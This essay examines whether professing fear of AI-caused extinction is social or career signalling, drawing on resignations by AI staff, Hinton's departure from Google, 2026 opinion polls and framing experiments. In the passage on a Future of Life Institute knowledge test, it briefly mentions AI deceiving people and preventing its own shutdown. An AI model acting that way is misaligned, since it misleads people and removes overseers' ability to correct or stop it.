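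They call this a guess, but they have a motive for making it, because it lets them explain why people who have heard their arguments go on building AI without admitting that those people may have found the arguments weak. Calmness is also unreliable evidence, since surgeons and soldiers talk calmly about death, and people who have feared something for ten years seldom look frightened every day.

Still, their version of the charge is more precise than the critics'. It specifies the audience, the executives' friends and donors in about 2015, and the impression the executives wanted to make. Its evidence is that the executives did not try to stop what they said they feared. It applies only to people who profess the belief and act against it, so it does not apply to Kokotajlo and Coxon.

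### Why giving something up is ambiguous

A public resignation is more credible evidence than a speech that someone believes AI may cause extinction, because people who hold that belief give up less by resigning than people who don't. Suppose two engineers each have $1 million in shares that they can sell in five years but will lose if they resign now. One thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that AI kills everyone before then, so the shares are worth only $500,000 to her. The other puts the chance at 1 per cent, so his shares are worth $990,000 to him. If resigning publicly would bring either of them fame and job offers worth $700,000, only the first engineer would gain by doing it.

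Giving up shares is a costly signal in Spence's sense, so observers who see an engineer do it can fairly conclude that she is afraid. NDTV's *Anthropic Whistleblower Left Money On The Table To Warn Against AI Threat* comments that each time someone gives up real money to say he is scared, others find the warning a little harder to dismiss. An employee who wants people to listen to her therefore also has a reason to give something up, and she may be honest in doing so.

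If fame came to be worth $1.2 million, the calm engineer would gain by resigning too, and observers would no longer learn anything from a resignation. The attention Coxon received may have moved the value of fame closer to that figure. The next person to resign from an AI company with a warning will know that a hundred million people might read it, so observers should want to know more about what that person is giving up.

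Resigning is a small sacrifice for somebody who is already rich, hates the job or has a better offer, however much they fear AI. An observer should compare the person who left with colleagues in a similar position who stayed.

Even a sacrifice that proves someone's belief is sincere doesn't show how they came to hold it. An engineer who came to fear AI because doing so won her friends' admiration may give up her shares as readily as one who found the arguments convincing.

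A resignation counts against the claim that people profess the belief to show that they are clever or that mental work deserves high pay. Giving up half a million dollars doesn't demonstrate intelligence, and giving up pay for mental work does little to show that the work deserves it. Observers learn from a resignation that the person is committed, or perhaps brave.

People who resign without telling anyone why would be better evidence against signalling than people who announce their reasons. If employees who privately give high estimates of the risk resign more often than equally well-paid colleagues who give low ones, and say nothing about it in public, a wish for admiration can't explain the difference. News reports would miss these resignations, but a researcher could look for them by surveying the staff of AI companies anonymously and following them for several years.

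## Can signalling explain the belief among people with no career stake?

Most people who say that AI might wipe out humanity have little or no career or financial stake in the claim, such as a research grant or shares in an AI company. But they may still care what others think of them, so a defender of the signalling account can replace career interests with social standing. The account then applies to nearly everyone, and opinion polls become evidence for or against it.

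### What could they gain?

Members of the public who say they fear extinction from AI could win their friends' approval or a reputation for being well informed. They gain almost nothing by telling a pollster, who will combine each answer with a thousand others. Polls therefore measure the belief when most of the social reward for stating it is absent, although some people may answer a pollster as they would answer their friends.

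A historian or chemist who warns of extinction may get interviews and more readers than her own subject offers, but she may also lose her colleagues' respect. *Big bang, low bar*, an academic article that replies to critics of the warnings, discusses an editorial in *Nature* that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". It also mentions a *Washington Post* report on the popularity of such fears at universities like Stanford, in which critics said the claims were closer to religion than to research. The same warning could raise a professor's standing with her students and lower it with the editors who judge her papers. Anyone who explains academics' belief as signalling therefore first has to find out what their colleagues admire. Some academics also do have a career stake, because philosophers and economists can apply for grants to study AI risk.

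### Hinton after Google

Geoffrey Hinton gave up his main career stake when he left Google in May 2023 to speak freely, which suggests the job had kept him quieter than he wanted to be. According to Lichtenberg, Hinton once believed that general AI was decades away, but came to expect it sooner and put the chance of an AI-driven catastrophe at 10 to 20 per cent.

Geoffrey Hinton could still enjoy the attention, and some people would like to end their careers as the scientist who warned the world. Pride might also play a part, since believing that neural networks could end humanity means believing that his life's work was important. But Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, has as much reason to be proud and dismisses the danger, so pride can't explain why he and Hinton disagree.

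A wish for attention is harder to rule out. Hinton kept giving warnings after winning a Nobel Prize in 2024, when he can hardly have needed more standing, but people who like attention may still want more when they already have plenty.

An anonymous survey of retired AI professors would be more useful than one man's biography. They understand the technology, expect no more promotions, and would have nobody to impress because their answers would be anonymous. If they were about as worried as working researchers, that would suggest that careers make little difference to the belief. AI Impacts finds its respondents through recent conference papers, so its surveys probably include few retired people. Researchers would also have to check how closely the professors still follow the field, because someone who stopped reading in 2015 might be calm only for that reason.

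### What the polls asked

Pollsters asked Americans about extinction in several ways in 2026. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), written for the magazine The Argument, reports how many voters think AI is likely to make humanity extinct. In a poll for Politico, the research firm Public First asked how large the risk is, and The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) gives the results. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers concern about human survival. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* covers the end of the human race through any technology, which would include nuclear weapons. YouGov's *Technology and Its Effects* (2026) gives that survey's dates and sample.

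| Poll | Sample | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 18 February to 1 March | 2,177 adult citizens | Concern that a technology will end the human race | 41% very or somewhat concerned |
| Jain, 29 May to 3 June | 3,008 registered voters | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% think it likely |
| Public First for Politico, 13 to 15 September | 2,064 adults | How great the risk is that AI destroys humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
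| Quinnipiac University Poll, published 30 September | Adults nationwide | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 38% very, 35% somewhat concerned |

These results are compatible, because somebody who puts the chance of extinction at one in a hundred could be "somewhat concerned" about it without calling it likely. News reports can hide such differences. The summary of The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes about two-thirds of people as warning of a moderate risk, but only 26 per cent chose "moderate", and another 37 per cent chose something worse.

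The survival question also covers concerns outside the usual extinction argument. When Quinnipiac asked people which worried them more, 52 per cent chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent chose AI agents acting by themselves. Even if everyone in the second group was among the 73 per cent concerned about survival, they would make up less than half of those concerned. The others may fear a dictator or terrorist using AI, which does not require believing that intelligence decides who controls the world.

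General worry about AI is also distinct from belief in extinction risk. In YouGov's *AI* (2026), a survey of 1,099 citizens between 31 March and 2 April, 46 per cent expected AI to affect society badly, and 28 per cent expected the same for their own lives. Someone who expects layoffs and fake videos would be among the 46 per cent even if they had never thought about extinction.

The 17 per cent who told Public First that AI will almost certainly destroy humanity are far more pessimistic than the typical AI researcher. But few people who profess such views treat them as urgent. In The Argument's poll, 27 per cent of voters thought extinction likely, but only 6 per cent put AI among their two most important issues. Since 25 per cent thought extinction likely without ranking AI that high, about 2 per cent did both. So roughly 7 per cent of the voters who thought extinction likely ranked AI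 that high, compared with about 5 per cent of everyone else (4 of the remaining 73). Rounding could change these figures a little, but expecting AI to end humanity seems to make hardly any difference to whether a voter cares about AI as an issue.

This could mean that many of these people don't really expect extinction, or that they think politicians can't prevent it. Either way, it is hard to explain by signalling, because people who valued the belief for how it made them look should have been glad to bring up AI when asked what mattered to them.

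### Why people reject the 2023 statement

In 2023 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, found that 59 per cent of Americans agreed with the one-sentence statement on extinction and 26 per cent disagreed. It then put the statement to new respondents and asked them to explain their answers. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* sorts the comments of the 31.2 per cent of this second group who disagreed.

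The most common objection, made in 36 per cent of the comments, was that other problems matter more, above all climate change. Of these comments, 23.4 per cent rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, and 21.6 per cent said that AI was not a threat yet. One man recalled writing a paper in 1984 on how AI would destroy humanity, and observed that "here we are 39 years later". Another said he couldn't get Siri to take down his text messages. Smaller groups thought that people would always control AI or mentioned its benefits (8.8 per cent each).

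Agreeing with the statement means ranking AI with pandemics and nuclear war, so a person can reject it and still fear extinction. Only about 7 per cent of everyone asked objected that AI would not cause extinction (23.4 per cent of 31.2 per cent), though more people presumably thought so without writing it down. Someone who agreed may also have thought the risk tiny but still worth a government's attention.

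The comments also suggest that few sceptics were trying to look superior to people who worry. Only 2.9 per cent of the objectors brought up science fiction, whereas we might expect a lot of mockery if people dismissed the risk to look level-headed. Most gave an ordinary reason, such as a more urgent problem. A stated reason needn't be the real one, though, and objectors who put climate change first may have been signalling their politics.

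### Do people with more pay and education worry more?

If people profess the belief because they prize intelligence and want to justify high pay for mental work, concern should rise with income and schooling. But concern about AI in general mostly falls as income rises. An April 2025 Quinnipiac University poll found that 60 per cent of people in households with more than $200,000 a year expected AI to do more good than harm in their daily lives, while 59 per cent of those in households with less than $50,000 expected more harm than good.

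*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries. Men and better-off people were more optimistic about AI, while women and people on lower incomes were more concerned about its bad effects. *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues, 2022) also cites several older surveys in which people with white-collar jobs, higher incomes and more education were more likely to think AI would benefit society.

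Differences by education were smaller in a March 2026 survey of 6,594 people by Blue Rose Research (2026). Among white graduates, 46 per cent were optimistic about AI and 44 per cent pessimistic, compared with 41 and 43 per cent among white people without a degree. The main difference was that graduates were more likely to have a view.

These findings count against the prediction only indirectly. A lawyer may expect AI to make her daily life easier and also think it might kill everyone, as some of the worried investors who own Nvidia shares do. To test the claim properly, a poll has to ask rich and poor people about extinction.

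Few published figures break down belief in extinction risk by income or occupation. The Blaze asked Politico for more detail about the people in Politico's September poll but got no reply before its deadline, so it could not report how views on extinction differed between men and women or rich and poor. The Argument keeps its full breakdowns for paying subscribers. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) split the answers of 1,320 adults surveyed in June and July by party, age and use of AI, but not by income or occupation. The comparison would be easy to make, because Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) already asks workers whether their job is white-collar or blue-collar and could compare the two groups' answers to the question about human survival.

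In October 2025 Clearer Thinking, a website about reasoning and decisions, asked 403 Americans how concerned they were about 16 possible problems with AI, from low-quality content to superintelligence. Extinction was not a separate item. *What concerns people about AI?*, by Travis M., reports that each person's average concern had no clear relation to income, education, social class, politics or how much they thought they knew about AI. Women and people who described themselves as spiritual were slightly more concerned. All the personal characteristics together accounted for only 8 per cent of the variation in concern.

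A study of this size would usually detect a correlation of about 0.14 or more, so it could have missed a weak link with income. The analysis also entered income, education and class together. Because these overlap, each can look unimportant even if they matter jointly. But the study should have detected a strong tendency for well-paid, educated people to worry more, and it found no such tendency. It also found a link between worry and spirituality, which we would hardly expect if people used the worry to display a scientific mind.

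In a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates, about 40 per cent agreed with the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI, compared with 70 per cent of 1,001 American voters in a YouGov poll of July 2023, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. The 30-point gap is much too large to be chance, but some of it may come from how the surveys were run, since Rethink Priorities found 59 per cent agreement with the same statement among the general public. Age may matter too. Among those who rejected the statement in the Rethink Priorities survey, the younger half were more likely than the older half to say that other problems mattered more (43 per cent against 28).

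If the Harvard figures are even roughly right, agreeing with the statement is a bad way to seem like a student at an elite university. About 60 per cent of the students did not agree with it, compared with 30 per cent of voters.

The other comparison is by industry. YouGov found that 43 per cent of people who had ever worked in the technology industry were concerned that a technology would end the human race, against 41 per cent of all citizens. Those who had worked in the industry made up 16 per cent of the sample, or about 350 people, so the margin of error on their figure is around 5 points. Some of them may have been receptionists or drivers. But the survey gives no sign that people who have worked near programmers are unusually concerned.

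### Is the fear a party badge?

People could also profess the belief to show which political side they are on, as some Republicans do by denying climate change. Opinions that work this way should differ sharply between parties. In the Politico poll, 17 per cent of people on each side, judged by their 2024 presidential vote, thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. Including those who answered "significant" or "moderate" raises the figures to 72 per cent on the left and 61 per cent on the right. YouGov's question about technology produced a similar gap, with 46 per cent of Democrats and 37 per cent of Republicans concerned.

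These gaps are real but modest. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at the Annenberg Public Policy Center, finds the lack of polarisation on AI striking when Americans divide by party on almost everything else. A listener can tell very little about how someone votes from their fear of AI, so expressing that fear is a poor way to signal support for either party.

This may change. In the same Politico poll, 58 per cent on the left and 44 per cent on the right wanted to pause AI development, a wider gap than the one over the danger itself. If politicians in one party adopt the cause, their voters may express more fear and the other party's voters less. A poll that tracked the same people through such a change could show how much of their professed belief depends on their party.

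### Trust, distrust and dislike of change

The hairdresser may simply defer to experts who warn of extinction, as people can do without an audience. One writer, for example, would not be reassured until Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates were.

Distrust could produce the same fear. Quinnipiac found that 74 per cent of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Someone who thinks these leaders are reckless will expect them to build something dangerous, whatever they say in public. People could both trust the scientists and distrust the executives, so a survey would have to ask about each separately. If fear rises with trust in scientists, deference is probably part of the explanation. The same goes for suspicion if fear rises with distrust of companies.

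It is unclear whether knowing more about AI makes people more worried about it. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on AI risk, reported that people who scored highly on its test of AI knowledge were more likely to think AI's risks were a good reason not to build expert-level or superhuman systems. But the test included questions about AI's ability to deceive people and to prevent its own shutdown. People who already think AI is dangerous would do well on such questions, so the score partly measures the worry it is supposed to explain. Clearer Thinking asked people to rate their own knowledge and found no relation with concern, although only ten respondents called themselves experts.

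Robin Hanson's suggestion that fear of AI is mostly fear of change has some support. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues surveyed 3,524 American adults in spring 2021 and found that their attitudes to AI depended partly on general risk aversion and on what they call techno-scepticism, an unease with new technology and the motives of those who develop it. But the survey covered uses such as medical diagnosis and predictive policing, and it predates ChatGPT. The statistical model also assumes that values shape attitudes to AI, so it can't show which came first.

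In Clearer Thinking's study, people who were very worried about one problem with AI tended to be worried about the others. Correlations between pairs of concerns averaged 0.48, and a single general factor accounted for about half of the variation. We would expect this if many people are generally uneasy about AI. It is harder to explain as an attempt to signal intelligence, because the related worries include AI-written school essays. However, some people choose high numbers on every question, and this alone would make the concerns look more closely related than they are.

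### How a warning spreads

The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein describe a process they call an availability cascade. People judge a danger partly by how easily it comes to mind, so when somebody expresses a fear, others find it more plausible and repeat it, which makes it more plausible still. Lichtenberg applies this to the reaction to Jacob Coxon's resignation. He notes that a cascade can amplify a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience doesn't make him more credible than the people who resigned before him with a similar message.

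A related model, the information cascade, shows how this can happen to people who reason well and want only to be right. Suppose an AI danger has a 50 per cent chance of being real, and each person privately reads something that points to the truth 70 per cent of the time. The first two people both announce that they are worried. The third has read something reassuring. The two warnings multiply the odds that the danger is real by (0.7 ÷ 0.3)², and her own reading multiplies them by 0.3 ÷ 0.7. That leaves odds of 7 to 3, or a 70 per cent chance that it is real, so she announces that she is worried too. Everyone after her is in the same position and does the same.

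If the danger is not real, the first two people are both misled 9 per cent of the time (0.3 × 0.3). A thousand people may then share a fear that rests on what two of them read. False reassurance starts just as easily when the danger is real. Nobody in this example cares what others think of her, so the spread of an opinion through a crowd doesn't show that anyone is signalling. Kuran and Sunstein's account also includes people who repeat a view to keep the approval of those around them, which overlaps with conformity and signalling. Asking people for their views in private would help to separate those who repeat a view for approval from those who were persuaded by what others believe.

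Lichtenberg thinks the backlash against data centres prepared the audience for Coxon. By September 2026, polls put opposition to a local data centre at 71 per cent or higher. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn't Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* treats fear of extinction and dislike of data centres as distinct kinds of opposition to the same industry. A poll could settle whether the two overlap by asking the same people about both. Clearer Thinking's study can't settle this because its list did not include data centres.

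To detect a cascade, a pollster would need to ask the same question about extinction before and after Coxon's post. The Argument asked about extinction in June and Politico did in September, but they worded their questions too differently to compare. Quinnipiac did repeat a question about AI's effect on daily life, and the share who expected more harm than good, 53 per cent, had barely changed since March. The autumn's warnings may have made people more afraid of extinction, but they don't seem to have made them more pessimistic about AI in general.

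### What extinction warnings do to other worries

Some critics think talk of extinction distracts from harms AI already does, such as spreading misinformation or treating people unfairly. They add that this distraction suits technology companies, which would give them a motive to encourage the fear. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the distraction claim in three experiments with 10,800 people.

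Hoes and Gilardi recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June, all through Prolific. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read five about its immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. They had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, to keep the writing style the same across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how serious they would be.

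Reading about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. It did not consistently lower their concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, their ratings of how serious those harms would be fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, a borderline significant result after correction for multiple hypotheses. In the third, the ratings rose by 0.11, a change small enough to be chance. Participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones regardless of what they had read.

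This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people forget about bias or job losses. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* treats the result as an example of a general rule that people who worry about one AI risk tend to worry about others, and Clearer Thinking's correlations fit that. But governments and newspapers have limited time even if individual readers can worry about two things at once, as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, points out. The review leaves open whether talk of extinction shifts funding or regulators' attention, so a company could still gain from the fear in that way.

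Participants in the experiments read the headlines for a research study, with no friends to impress, and still rated AI as more dangerous. Exposure to a warning can therefore change what people report without any social reward. The effect was small, though, and some of it may come from reading anything about AI, since the control group saw no headlines, or from participants guessing what the researchers wanted. Trippenbach and colleagues, who want to mobilise the public about AI, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group, well behind jobs and children. They think people avoid reminders of death. If so, most people would not bring up a fear of extinction in order to be liked.

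### From salary to standing

The great advantage of the career version of signalling is that people with no career in AI can serve as a comparison group. The social version has no such group, because everyone has a social life. Once the reward can be any kind of standing, a defender can find a motive for anyone, including the hairdresser, Hinton and a recluse who blogs. It therefore matters even more that the defender names in advance the audience and the trait being signalled.

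Voicing ordinary concern about human survival is a poor way to seem clever to the general public, because most people share it. Quinnipiac put the share of Americans who are concerned at 73 per cent. Even if the cleverest tenth of Americans were all concerned, learning that someone was concerned would raise the chance that she was in that tenth only from 10 per cent to about 14 (10 ÷ 73). Lack of concern is rarer, at 25 per cent, so it could in principle be a much stronger signal. If the cleverest tenth were all unconcerned, learning that someone was unconcerned would raise the chance to 40 per cent (10 ÷ 25).

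A stronger statement might still work as a signal. Only 17 per cent of people told Public First that AI will almost certainly destroy humanity, and by the same arithmetic, saying so could raise the chance to 59 per cent. If the wider theory is right, near-certainty should be most common among people whose friends would be impressed by it. Politico's figures show no difference by vote, but a voter's party reveals little about whether her friends admire people who fear AI.

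A pollster could test the prediction by asking people how many of their friends worry about extinction from AI, and whether their friends would think better or worse of them for saying that they worry too. Worried friends can also pass on arguments or make a person want to fit in, so the pollster would need to compare people who have the same number of worried friends but differ in whether they expect admiration for voicing the fear. If those who expect admiration are no more likely to profess the fear, social standing adds nothing to the explanation. If they are more likely to, the pollster would have to check that they don't expect admiration merely because they are so convinced that they assume everyone else is too.
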